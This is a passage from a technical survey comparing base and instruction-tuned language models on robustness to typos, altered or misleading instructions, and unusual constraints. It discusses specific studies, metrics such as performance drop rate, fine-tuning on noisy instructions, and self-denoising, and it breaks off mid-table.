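Tuned models cope with damaged wording much better than base models when writing a free response without examples to follow. On questions with a single correct answer, studies so far show no consistent advantage for tuned models.

### Instructions as text to continue

Because a base model treats an instruction as text to continue, solved examples in the prompt often matter more than the instruction's wording.

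*Deconstructing In-Context Learning* (Shivagunde, Lialin and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models, seven of them base models, on eight classification tasks and two short-answer tasks, with different parts of the prompt removed. A full prompt contained a task description, four solved examples, and a short question such as "Which emotion is expressed in this tweet?" after each example and after the test item. With the description and the question but no examples, the base model GPT2-xl averaged 1.6 out of 100 and OPT-30B averaged 2.7. Scores rose sharply when the prompt included examples. The low scores don't prove that the models misunderstood the tasks, because each model could write only ten tokens and, on the classification tasks, had to match the stored answer exactly.

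| Average score | GPT2-xl (base) | OPT-30B (base) | OPT-30B-IML-MAX (tuned) | Llama-2-70B (base) | Llama-2-70B-chat (tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 28.1 | 38.3 | 49.0 | 49.1 | 48.8 |
| Examples and real instructions | 40.7 | 45.6 | 67.7 | 64.5 | 63.4 |
| Examples and random words | 40.4 | 40.5 | 49.8 | 48.2 | 52.7 |

For the last row, the researchers replaced every instruction with random English words. GPT2-xl did almost as well with these as with real instructions, and far better than with examples alone. Repetition seems to explain this. GPT2-xl scored 0.6 when random words followed only the test item, and 33.0 when they also followed one example. The words presumably signaled that an answer comes next, which a model trained to continue patterns can learn from a single repetition.

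GPT2-xl was therefore robust to this damage only because it made little use of the instructions' meaning. OPT-30B's tuned version gained 18.7 points from real instructions, compared with 7.3 for the base model, so it could also lose more when they became nonsense. The Llama-2 pair doesn't follow this pattern, since random words lowered the base model's score by 16.3 points and the chat model's by 10.7. Shivagunde and colleagues used the same prompt layout for every model and acknowledge that this may have affected the tuned ones.

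### Why base models copy misspellings

A base model may understand a misspelt request and still respond badly. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this by changing only how requests were split into tokens, not their spelling. For example, a model might receive "cat" as three separate characters. Both the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B could still repeat such words correctly more than 90% of the time. But when asked which of two words was misspelt, an oddly split one or a real misspelling, the base model chose correctly 48% of the time and the instruct model 56%, about the rate of guessing. This suggests the altered requests looked full of typos to both models.

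The post-trained versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 wrote far more fluent responses than the base models, and much of the improvement came from SFT alone. At most 32% of the words the base models wrote were among the 10,000 most common English words. Asked for a recipe, one base model began "I aam glade tio hear tio hear". It had picked up the topic but also imitated the apparent misspellings, as one would expect from a model trained only to continue text.

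Zheng and colleagues then fine-tuned a small Llama base model in several ways to find out which part of SFT mattered. After ordinary SFT, 79% of the model's words were common English words. When they removed the template that separates the instruction from the response, the figure fell to 7%. A plain "Question" and "Answer" layout preserved the benefit, but applying the chat template to arbitrarily divided passages of text did not (18%). The model apparently has to learn from real pairs of instructions and responses that a response is a separate turn and need not share the instruction's spelling.

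Fluent responses can still be wrong. Across 20 benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept 91% of its normal performance when it received text one character at a time, while OLMo-2-7B-Instruct kept 62%. Zheng and colleagues did not run base models on these benchmarks, so the figures don't show how much tuning contributed to correct answers.

*Decoding-Level Taboo* (2026) disturbs the model's output rather than the instruction. It blocks tokens the model would otherwise be likely to write and counts how many previously solved problems the model still gets right. With the mildest blocking, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B kept 8% of its correct answers on school mathematics, while the instruct version kept 48%. Llama-3.1-8B showed almost no such benefit (14% and 16%), and the gap on trivia questions was small in every model family. Tuning may therefore help some models recover during multi-step reasoning,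 but that is a different skill from reading a damaged request.

### Typos in the question

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest direct comparison of base and instruct models on typos. It covers nine base models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and their instruct versions. The tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another, reading comprehension, general knowledge, mathematics and translation, in up to 12 languages.

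Their program imitated human typing errors by swapping, adding, dropping or replacing letters based on each language's keyboard. It added typos equal in number to 10%, 40% or 70% of the words, and left numbers unchanged so that a typo could not alter the correct answer to a sum. The typos went into the test questions but not the task instructions, and each prompt included three solved examples. The experiment therefore measured how well models handled questions with typos when the instructions had none.

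Instruct models scored higher than base models on clean questions, but they often lost at least as many points at typo rates of 10% and 40%. On mathematics, the Gemma instruct models' scores fell from about 48 to 33 at the 40% rate. Adding more examples raised scores without narrowing the gap between clean and misspelt questions. Zhao and colleagues conclude that tuning improves performance but not robustness, and suggest that the prompts developers use for tuning are too clean. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) tests whether damaging the instructions during training helps.

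The way researchers generate typos also has a large effect. At the 70% rate, Gemma-3-4B's instruct version scored 38.8 on mathematics with keyboard-based typos, but 12.0 with typos that didn't follow the keyboard layout. Zhao and colleagues suggest that realistic typos are easier because similar ones appear in the models' pretraining text. Two studies with the same "70% typo rate" may therefore damage the wording to very different degrees.

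### Points lost and shares lost

The conclusion that tuning doesn't improve robustness depends partly on measuring the drop in points rather than as a percentage of the original score. If typos reduced an instruct model's score from 80 to 68 and a base model's from 40 to 32, the instruct model would lose more points (12 versus 8) but a smaller percentage of its score (15% versus 20%).

| | Instruct model (80 → 68) | Base model (40 → 32) |
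|---|---|---|
| Points lost | 12 | 8 |
| Share of clean score lost | 15% | 20% |
| Increase in wrong answers | 60% (20 → 32) | 13% (60 → 68) |

The instruct model loses more points but a smaller share of its score. The share is often called the *performance drop rate*:

$$\text{PDR} = 1 - \frac{\text{score on damaged prompts}}{\text{score on clean prompts}}$$

One reason to prefer the share is that typos may make some questions unreadable for any model. If they ruin 15% of the questions, a model that scored 80 falls to about 68 and one that scored 40 to about 34. The first loses twice as many points, although neither is better at reading typos. But someone who has to correct a model's mistakes may care more about the number of wrong answers, and by that measure the instruct model in the table declines much more.

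Zhao and colleagues compare model sizes by the share of the score lost, but they compare base and instruct models by the number of points lost. The Gemma instruct models fell from 48 to 33, a loss of 15 points, or 31%. A base model that started at 30 and lost the same 15 points would lose half its score. So wherever an instruct model started higher than its base model and lost the same number of points, it was more robust by share. The study provides good evidence that tuned models are still vulnerable to typos, but weaker evidence that tuning doesn't make them less vulnerable.

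### Does LANTERN contradict the typo study?

In *LANTERN*, Kodavali and Singh (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion, finding that instruct models were more robust than base models. They tested 12 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on altered prompts from IFEval, the benchmark of constraints that a program can check. Performance fell by 2.85% on average and by about 4% for Llama models.

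However, the altered prompts contained no typos. Kodavali and Singh changed the constraints themselves, for example by replacing a ban on commas with a ban on semicolons or a request for two answers with a request for four, and adjusted the checking program to match. They therefore tested whether models could follow a different, correctly spelt instruction. Some changes also made a prompt easier or harder, since avoiding semicolons is surely easier than avoiding commas. One change produced a contradictory prompt, which requires a response "in all lowercase letters" and then forbids lowercase letters. The program accepts only capitals, so a model fails if it obeys the first requirement or points out the conflict in ordinary prose.

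The case for instruct models in this test rests partly on their higher scores than their base versions, which show greater ability but not necessarily greater robustness. Kodavali and Singh do not report how much smaller the instruct models' losses were.

LANTERN also tests models on real typos, using the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU with no solved examples in the prompts. The table shows accuracy before and after Kodavali and Singh put typos in half the words of each question, and the brackets give the share of accuracy lost.

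| | Base model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.6 → 44.6 (10%) | 56.9 → 52.3 (8%) |
| Gemma 7B | 61.8 → 58.3 (6%) | 50.2 → 43.6 (13%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.4 → 57.7 (9%) | 68.0 → 60.9 (10%) |
| Mistral 7B | 59.1 → 52.7 (11%) | 59.6 → 53.9 (10%) |

The instruct version did better in two pairs and worse in the other two, whether one counts points or shares. Its advantages were only 0.5 and 0.7 points, while its disadvantages were 3.2 and 1.4 points. Average standard deviations across three random sets of changes ranged from about 0.5 to 1 point, so the two advantages could easily be noise. The pairs split the same way when the researchers removed letters instead. LANTERN's results on actual typos therefore match Zhao and colleagues' finding that tuning brings no dependable gain, although only one of the two studies used solved examples.

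An older measure makes tuned models look worse. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, ignored whether responses were correct and measured how much a change of wording altered their probability. Their index is the average, over all ordered pairs of versions $x$ and $x'$ of the same prompt, of

$$d(x, x') = \frac{\big|\log P(y \mid x') - \log P(y \mid x)\big|}{L}$$

where $y$ is the model's response to $x$ and $L$ is the length of that response in tokens.

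When open-ended requests contained spelling errors, the tuned model had a higher sensitivity index than its base version in all four pairs tested. Tuning raised the index from 0.146 to 0.246 for Llama-2-7B and from 0.355 to 0.646 for OLMo-7B. On multiple-choice questions, the two Llama pairs barely changed, while the tuned versions of Mistral and OLMo were more sensitive. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) uses the same index and reports that ordinary instruction tuning often makes a model more sensitive than its base version.

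A low value on this index isn't always desirable, because a model that ignored its prompt completely would score zero. GPT2-xl's insensitivity to random words shows that a base model can come close to ignoring an instruction's meaning. Some of the extra sensitivity in tuned models may come from their closer attention to the request.

### Larger and more recent models

Most of these comparisons use small models because developers rarely release the base versions of their largest ones. In *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 alongside two smaller instruct models. They added typos to the prompts with Zhao and colleagues' program, and separately rewrote the prompts with rules that imitate the grammar and word choice of English learners. The table shows the share of IFEval prompts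 for which each model met every constraint.

| | Clean | Non-native phrasing | 70% typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.4% | 64.3% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.7% | 74.1% | 55.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 56.7% | 50.2% | 43.4% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 56.0% | 50.2% | 37.7% |

GPT-5.2 lost the most points to typos, 25.5 compared with 18.3 for Llama, but both lost about a third of their clean scores. The non-native phrasing lowered GPT-5.2's score by 14 points but barely affected DeepSeek's.

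Some of the damaged prompts no longer contained the original task. Members of the research team compared a sample with the originals and judged that only 63.3% of prompts at the 70% typo rate had kept both their meaning and their key information. If GPT-5.2 had failed every prompt that lost content and been unaffected by typos in the rest, its score would have fallen to about 50% ($0.784 \times 0.633$), slightly below its actual score of 52.9%. This estimate is rough because the sample covered six benchmarks and included only five IFEval prompts, but it suggests that missing information could account for much of the loss. Similarly, only 60% to 73% of the non-native versions kept their content.

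IFEval's scoring may also exaggerate the effect of typos. If a prompt requires a particular keyword and the typo program misspells it, a model that copies the misspelling will fail the check. Liu and colleagues limited most responses to 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words, so a model could not satisfy a constraint that required a longer response. This limit also lowers scores on clean prompts, so the figures are hard to compare with other IFEval results.

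The larger models were more robust on school mathematics. With 70% typos, GPT-5.2 fell from 96.8% to 91.0%, while Llama-3-8B fell from 76.9% to 58.1%. Non-native phrasing lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy on this test more than typos did, to an average of 77%. The study tested no base models, so we can't tell from it whether tuning, size or better pretraining made the larger models more robust.

### When a base model gives no usable answer

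Base models often respond in a form that the scoring program can't read. *The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) tested whether irrelevant emotional stories would sway models' decisions about loans, medical priority and grade appeals. The models had to apply written rules and return their decisions in a fixed data format. The base version of Qwen3 8B gave no valid output in 68.3% of 480 cases, compared with 0.2% for two instruct models.

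That left only 152 usable decisions from the base model. In these, the emotional stories lowered the approval rate by an estimated 2.1 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 17.6 points to a rise of 13.9. Chun and Elkins conclude that robustness to such stories comes from instruction tuning. Their data show that this base model struggled with the format, but the interval is too wide to show whether the stories affected its decisions. The comparison also used DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3 8B as the instruct models, not the tuned version of Qwen3 8B, so tuning was not the only difference.

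Researchers can exclude invalid responses or count them as wrong, and the choice can reverse a result. Suppose a base model gives 40 valid responses to 100 clean questions, 30 of them correct. With typos, it gives 20 valid responses, 16 of them correct. If invalid responses are excluded, accuracy rises from 75% to 80%, probably because the questions it still answers are easier, but if they are counted as wrong, accuracy falls from 30% to 16%. Counting them as wrong creates a different problem when the clean score is near zero, because the score has little room to fall. GPT2-xl scored 1.6 without examples, so damaged wording could not have lowered its score by more than 1.6 points.

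Faulty output or scoring can even make typos look helpful. In LANTERN, Kodavali and Singh tested Gemma 2 2B on MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options. When they put typos in a tenth of the words, the base version's score rose from 7.4% to 22.2% and the instruct version's from 9.4% to 28.9%. They describe the base version as robust, but both clean scores were below the 10% that guessing would give. A fault in the clean runs is much more likely than typos tripling the models' accuracy.

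Looser output rules can remove some of these failures. When Chun and Elkins let eight instruct models answer in ordinary prose, the share of invalid responses fell from 6% to zero. They did not try this with the base model, which might also have needed solved examples. A fair comparison would report the share of valid responses for clean and damaged prompts separately, since a typo that stops a model from answering is also a failure of robustness.

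## What does supervised fine-tuning teach a model about instructions?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) seems to teach a model mainly what a response should look like. Much of the ability to connect a request with a fitting answer comes from pretraining, although SFT on the right data can make a model attend more closely to the instruction.

There are two accounts of what a model learns during SFT. On the *reading account*, it learns from pairs of instructions and responses to treat the instruction as a description of the task and to do that task. On the *response account*, it mainly learns the form of a good response, such as the usual layout and length, or which labels count as answers. The SFT loss is compatible with both, because a model can make the example responses more probable either by using the instruction or by making text of that kind more probable after any instruction.

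The two accounts have different implications for faulty instructions. A model that reads instructions closely should do worse when damage removes part of their meaning, and it should follow a misleading description. A model that has learned only the form of the response would lose little in either case, because it makes little use of the instruction. Tuned models may also read instructions but have learned to do so in pretraining, in which case SFT would explain why they answer a request more than why they understand it.

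### Altered and misleading instructions: the 2023 experiments

Kung and Peng (2023) provided the best early support for the response account. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, they fine-tuned T5-large (770 million parameters) on a large collection of English tasks and tested it on tasks it had not seen. Each prompt normally contained a definition of the task and one or two solved examples. In one version, they removed the meaning from the definitions. Classification tasks kept only a list of permitted answers, such as "Label: 1. Label: 2.", and free-writing tasks had no definition at all. Models trained and tested this way did almost as well as models given the full definitions.

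With up to 50 training items per task, models trained on incorrect answers in the right format performed almost the same as models trained on correct answers. With 200, those trained on correct answers did slightly better.

Guessing explains much of the improvement from SFT in these experiments. Before tuning, T5-large gave a permitted answer to only 27% of the classification questions and got 13% right. After training on a single item per task, it gave a permitted answer 97% of the time and got 43% right, about the same as picking a permitted answer at random (42.6%). Accuracy rose to 52% with 200 items per task, so further training taught the model more than which answers were permitted.

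These results show that a model can learn such tasks without definitions, but a model trained on definitions might still use them. Kung and Peng tested this with Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA tuned on 52,000 varied instructions. Replacing the definitions with stubs at test time lowered its classification accuracy by 3.4 points. On free-writing tasks, where no list of labels reveals the task, its score for overlap with the reference answers fell by 9.6 points. That supports the reading account, as does the earlier finding that the tuned version of OPT-30B gained much more from real instructions than the base model did.

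In *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) tested whether tuned models depend on familiar wording. They asked 36 graduate students in natural language processing to write new instructions for benchmark tasks. Five tuned models scored 2.2 to 5.6 points lower on average with the new instructions than with wordings from their training data. The researchers then gave the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 six kinds of instruction on seven tasks.

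| Instruction | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Familiar, from the most similar training task | 60.5% |
| Familiar, but for a different task | 57.4% |
| Correct, newly written by the students | 56.8% |
| Correct, written by the task's designer | 56.4% |
| Random irrelevant text | 39.3% |
| Familiar, but telling the model not to do the task | 30.0% |

Wrong but familiar instructions therefore beat correct but unfamiliar ones, though by only 0.6 to 1.0 points, with standard deviations of about 2. The wrong instructions beat the designers' correct ones on just three of the seven tasks, and one task accounts for their entire average lead (78.9% against 58.3%). The wrong instructions also specified the same output format as the correct ones, which probably helped.

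The negated instructions are better evidence of whether Flan-T5 used what its instructions said. A model that ignored its instructions would have scored about 60% with the negated ones, but Flan-T5 scored half that, so it evidently used some of their meaning, though not consistently. Negation barely lowered accuracy on one task and slightly raised it on another.

People do not always follow instructions literally either, so *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023) compared them with tuned models. Each item contained two sentences, and the standard task was to judge whether the second followed from the first. Misleading prompts asked a different question, such as whether the sentences had many words in common. The researchers chose sentence pairs that gave the two questions opposite answers, so each "yes" or "no" showed which question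 the participant had answered.

People generally answered the question in the prompt. T0++ and Flan-T5 often judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, whatever the prompt asked, and GPT-3.5 did so to a lesser extent. GPT-4 behaved more like people overall but varied a lot between prompts. When one prompt asked whether the two sentences had the same meaning, GPT-4 instead judged whether the second followed from the first on every item, which people never did. Each misleading prompt had only five items, so results for single prompts are rough. OpenAI had disclosed too little about GPT-4's training to determine which stage made the difference.

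People and models scored similarly when given irrelevant prompts. When the text between the sentences was a remark about Middle English grammar, people scored 79% on the standard task and the four models scored between 67% and 83%. Doing well with an irrelevant instruction is poor evidence that a model doesn't read its instructions, because people also fall back on the most natural task.

### Training without any instructions

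Two studies from 2024 removed the instruction from training altogether. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned base models on 1,030 responses with the matching instructions deleted. The loss is the SFT loss without $x$:

$$L_{\text{response}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i})$$

This training cannot teach a model which response belongs to which instruction. Hewitt and colleagues then gave the models ordinary instructions, and a model judge compared their responses with those of a model trained on the complete pairs. The table shows the models' win rates against that model.

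| Change to the base model | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| SFT on responses only | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| SFT on school mathematics only | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| SFT on poems only | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| SFT on chess games only | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Three hand-written rules, no training | 24.4% | – |

Training on a narrow task such as poetry, with its instructions included, also produced models that could answer general questions in prose. The exception was the model trained on chess, which answered nearly everything with a list of moves.

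The hand-written rules are the most revealing case. At each step, Hewitt and colleagues multiplied the base model's probability for every possible next token $w$ by a second probability that came from the rules:

$$p(w \mid x, y_{<i}) = \frac{1}{Z}\; p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x, y_{<i})\; p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid y_{<i})$$

Here $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The rules made the response more likely to end as it grew longer, penalised tokens that had already appeared, and changed the probabilities of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. Because the instruction $x$ does not appear in the second factor, any connection between the user's request and the model's response must have come from the base model.

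Hewitt and colleagues also found that base models can already match responses to instructions. The base Llama-2-7B gave an instruction's own response a higher probability than a response to another instruction 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the tuned version. However, this test is easy because a model can pass by matching topics. A recipe for tiramisu mentions tiramisu, so a model can match it to the instruction without accounting for a phrase like "in three bullet points".

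One objection is that developers may have put instruction data into pretraining, as the OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 teams later did. This could apply to Llama 2, whose pretraining data is not public. But results were similar for the older OLMo-7B in this study, and its developers had not deliberately added instruction data.

An, Kim and Kim (2024) repeated the response-only experiment with newer models and human raters in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*. Across three training datasets, the raters found an average of 90% of the responses from Gemma-2-9B acceptable, and 84% of those from the smaller Gemma-2-2B. The raters also compared two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one trained only on responses and the other on instruction-response pairs. They called 72% to 82% of these comparisons a tie, depending on the dataset. In the rest, they preferred the version trained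 on pairs about three times as often as the other.

An and colleagues examined the cases where a judge preferred the version trained on pairs, and found that its responses' format often suited the instruction better. So the pairs do seem to teach a model which format suits which request. Models can also overlearn these formats, which becomes a problem when a user asks for something unusual.

In another experiment, An and colleagues added refusals to the response-only data. The refusals explained which policy a request had broken, but the model never saw the requests. It still learned to refuse unsafe requests nearly as often as a model trained on request-response pairs. To do this, it had to recognise that a new request broke a policy it had seen only in responses, which is hard to explain unless it understood the request.

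Together, these studies are good evidence that pretraining gives models a basic ability to read instructions. But they used well-formed requests, and a model that can recognise the topic of a clean request may still misread a corrupted one.

### Fine-tuning on damaged instructions

If SFT mainly teaches the form of a response, damaging the instructions in the training data should do little harm. Alajrami, Tan and Aletras tested this in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*. They combined three datasets into about 123,000 examples and damaged the instructions in six ways. They deleted function words such as "the" and "of", shuffled 25% of the words, deleted 25% at random, replaced 25% with a small language model's guesses, inserted extra words at about 25% of positions, or put typos in 25% of the words. They left the responses and any accompanying text, such as a passage to summarise, intact.

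They fine-tuned four base models on mixtures in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the instructions were faulty. They then tested the models on MMLU, on a set of hard reasoning tasks called BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), and on school mathematics, with the same six kinds of damage in some or all of the test instructions. The table compares models trained on 0% and 100% faulty instructions. Each cell gives accuracy on clean test instructions, then accuracy when every test instruction was faulty.

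| | MMLU, clean SFT | MMLU, noisy SFT | BBH, clean SFT | BBH, noisy SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 74.3 → 68.9 | 74.3 → 69.2 | 66.8 → 50.6 | 66.6 → 53.8 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 65.8 → 60.7 | 66.0 → 61.2 | 63.0 → 56.5 | 66.2 → 56.8 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 85.8 → 80.5 | 85.8 → 80.6 | 83.8 → 70.8 | 83.6 → 70.8 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 78.1 → 71.4 | 78.6 → 72.8 | 81.8 → 70.1 | 81.7 → 70.8 |

Damaging every training instruction lowered scores on tests with clean instructions by at most 0.2 points, as the response account predicts. It helped very little on tests with faulty instructions. Six of the eight gains were below one point, and scores typically varied by about half a point between runs. Solved examples in the prompts may have hidden some of the effect, since they show the model what to do even when the instruction doesn't.

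The largest gain was Qwen 7B's 3.2 points on BBH. The base model had scored 54.9 on the faulty BBH tests. Clean SFT lowered that score, and noisy SFT undid most of the loss. This could mean that SFT on clean instructions makes a model dependent on clean wording. But the other three models didn't show this drop on BBH, and when Qwen 7B had to answer without writing out its reasoning, the version with clean training did slightly better on faulty tests (43.2 against 42.1).

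The mathematics results are hard to interpret. Qwen 7B's base model scored 79.9 on clean tests, 12.5 when a quarter of the test instructions were faulty, and 42.7 when all of them were. Making more instructions faulty should not raise the score, so something other than the wording probably affected these figures.

In a further experiment, Alajrami and colleagues shuffled all the words in every training instruction. Llama-3.1 8B then scored 62.3 on clean BBH questions, compared with 60.9 after training on intact instructions, a difference of about one standard deviation. They suggest that noise keeps a model from depending on particular phrasings. The words themselves and the accompanying text may also have made the task obvious, so that word order hardly mattered.

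Noisy training does not seem to help when an important word is missing. After training only on damaged instructions, the 70-billion-parameter Llama correctly answered a question about which "sntnc" had the right order of adjectives, but failed on a similar question in which "following" had replaced "correct". These are single examples, but one would expect this result, because the second question gives no criterion for choosing an answer.

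### One training instruction and ten paraphrases

Companies often fine-tune a model for a single task, using the same instruction in every training example. Choi studied how this affects instruction sensitivity in models that had already been instruction-tuned. Choi trained each model to judge whether a passage answered a search query, using 10,000 query-passage pairs and one fixed instruction, and repeated the training with three random seeds.

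Choi then tested each model with ten paraphrases that did not appear in training. For each paraphrase, the model ranked 100 passages per query by how much more probability it gave "Relevant" than "Irrelevant". The score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant passages are nearer the top of the first ten. The table shows how much the score varied with the wording.

| | Before SFT | After SFT on instruction A | After SFT on instruction B |
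|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0905 | 0.0265 (−71%) | 0.0299 (−67%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0332 | 0.0143 (−57%) | 0.0152 (−54%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0126 | 0.0086 (−31%) | 0.0189 (+50%) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0086 | 0.0059 (−31%) | 0.0083 (−3%) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0174 | 0.0165 (−5%) | 0.0155 (−11%) |

The reductions at 1.7 and 4 billion parameters are large and statistically reliable. Before SFT, the smallest model's score ranged from 0.20 to 0.48 depending on the paraphrase. After SFT on instruction A, its worst score was 0.48, the same as its best score before. Average scores also rose at every size, from 0.37 to 0.52 for the smallest Qwen model and from 0.71 to 0.74 for the largest.

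For the 8-billion-parameter model, neither change in sensitivity is reliable, because both 95% confidence intervals include zero. The difference between the two training instructions is reliable (0.0103, interval 0.0021 to 0.0173). A third training instruction differed from A by almost the same amount. This larger model was already fairly stable before SFT, so it had less room to improve.

Instruction A was short, while the other two spelled out what counted as relevant. After training on B, the most detailed instruction, the 8-billion-parameter model did worst on the bare question "Does the passage answer the query?", scoring 0.690, slightly below its 0.702 before SFT. On a longer paraphrase, its score rose from 0.719 to 0.745. Perhaps the model had come to depend on the extra detail, but the instructions differed in several ways, and Choi does not claim to know which difference mattered.

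Among the other model families, Gemma's sensitivity was lower after training on A than on B with all three seeds, as with the largest Qwen model, but Gemma's confidence interval for the difference includes zero. Mistral did not show this pattern. All these results come from probability-based scoring, and Choi's shopping test suggests that free generation could give different results.

### Understanding or inattention?

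A model whose score stays the same across paraphrases may have understood that they all mean the same thing. It may also have stopped using the instruction. Training with one fixed instruction cannot distinguish between these. Write $I_0$ for the training instruction and $z$ for the query and passage. The loss for each example is then

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid I_0, z)$$

Since $I_0$ never changes, a model that computes its answer from $z$ alone can reach the same loss as one that uses the instruction, and its sensitivity would be zero. Choi's large reductions in the smaller models fit this explanation as well as they fit better understanding, and Choi acknowledges that the experiments don't identify the mechanism.

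To tell the two apart, a researcher has to change the instruction's meaning as well as its wording, for example by reversing the labels and telling the model to answer "Irrelevant" when the passage does answer the query. A model that judges 80% of passages correctly under the ordinary instruction should stay near 80% if it follows the new one. If it ignores the instruction, it will give the same answers as before and score 20%.

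Reversed labels can confuse even an attentive reader, so the test should also include changes that are easier to follow. The researcher might ask the model whether the passage mentions a date, and select passages where the answer differs from the relevance label, as Webson and colleagues did with their sentence pairs. Running the test before and after SFT would show whether the fine-tuning caused the inattention. Choi's experiments do not include this test.

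Experiments with games suggest that supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to ignore instructions. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) studies models fine-tuned to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and General Points, a card game. The Sokoban prompts always gave the same instructions for moving, and the General Points prompts always gave the face cards the same values. The models learned to respond to the parts of the prompt that varied, such as the position of the boxes, and to ignore the fixed instructions.

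Training on varied instructions greatly improved the models' play when the Sokoban instructions changed, but their success in a set of "Fake" environments collapsed, which makes sense if those environments reward a model for still following the old instructions. Keeping the fine-tuned model close to its base model also helped with changed instructions, but less than training on varied instructions did.

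When a new instruction changes the correct response, the model has to use the instruction to lower its loss. Paraphrases and typos leave the correct response unchanged, so a model can do well on such training data while relying less on the instruction. SFT on noisy instructions could therefore make scores more stable without making a model better at understanding corrupted instructions.

### Training remedies and self-denoising

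Simply adding paraphrases to the training data can lower accuracy. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters of the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 on instructions paraphrased by GPT-4, its accuracy with unfamiliar instructions fell by 7 to 9 points. They got better results by freezing the model and training only a short prefix, a set of adjustable numbers placed before the instruction. They also added a term to the loss that penalised the model for giving different output probabilities to a paraphrase and the original. On their subset of BIG-bench tasks, this raised accuracy with unfamiliar instructions from 51.9% to 53.7% for Flan-T5 and from 42.9% to 46.6% for Alpaca-7B.

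Another approach is to repair the instruction without changing the model. In *self-denoising*, a model receives the damaged instruction with some examples of repairs, and rewrites it before it goes into the actual prompt. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues, 2025) compared this with several alternatives, using Llama 3 8B Instruct and Flan-T5 Large on three tasks: judging grammar, judging the sentiment of film reviews, and deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. A program damaged the instructions by searching for the changes that hurt accuracy most, so the damage was worse than ordinary typing errors would cause.

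The table shows performance drop rates and how much of the average drop each method removed.

| Method | Drop with altered characters | Drop with replaced words | Average drop removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 17.4% | – |
| Majority vote over several rewritten instructions | 3.7% | 13.0% | 33.3% |
| Training internal representations to match | 5.3% | 11.3% | 33.8% |
| Self-denoising | 1.6% | 13.0% | 41.7% |
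| Repeated self-denoising | 1.5% | 12.5% | 44.3% |
| Repeated denoising by a fine-tuned model | 3.0% | 7.2% | 59.2% |

Simple self-denoising recovered about four-fifths of the performance lost to altered characters but only a quarter of that lost to replaced words. A misspelt word usually leaves enough clues to recover the original, whereas replacing a word can turn the instruction into a different, readable sentence. Training representations to match, which resembles Sun and colleagues' approach, worked slightly better than simple self-denoising on replaced words but much worse on altered characters.

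The most effective method on average uses a model fine-tuned specifically to clean up instructions at the time of use. Its advantage may be partly due to familiar material, because some of its 2,900 training pairs came from PromptBench, the library that also supplied the test instructions.

Noisy SFT looks weaker than self-denoising, although the studies used different models, tasks and kinds of instruction corruption. For Llama-3.1 70B on MMLU, noisy SFT reduced the drop rate from 8.6% to 7.4%, a reduction of about 14%. Its largest reduction was about 21%, for Qwen 7B on BBH. Self-denoising also needs no retraining, but it adds a step to repair each instruction. A company that applies one instruction to thousands of documents would need this step only once, while a chatbot would need it for every message.

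Repair also carries risks, because the model can misidentify which parts of an instruction are corrupted. Agrawal and colleagues found that self-denoising barely changed accuracy on clean instructions, but they tested only standard classification instructions. A model correcting errors might remove an odd but deliberate constraint, such as the comma ban. It would probably also fail to correct a misleading task description, since the text contains no visible error.

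## Why do tuned models falter when a constraint is unusual?

Tuned models fail on unusual constraints in two ways. Some ignore the constraint and give their ordinary response, while others obey it but write a much shorter and less informative answer. Habits learned in training probably contribute to both failures, but some failures also reflect the limits of what a model can do in a single attempt. Few experiments separate these two causes.

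### Obeying a ban with a poorer answer

The best evidence that answers get worse under unusual constraints comes from Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, who also found that scoring answers separately misses most of the loss in quality. They wrote 40 prompts that call for several paragraphs, such as "Explain how vaccines work to protect against diseases", and added one of eight bans to each. The bans were on commas, colons, semicolons, lists, the word "the", five linking words such as "however", commas together with colons, and commas together with lists.

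GPT-4o compared each model's answers with and without the ban and scored both for comprehensiveness. All seven instruct models did worse under the bans.

| Instruct model | Loss of comprehensiveness | Comparisons won by the answer without a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 17% | 78% |
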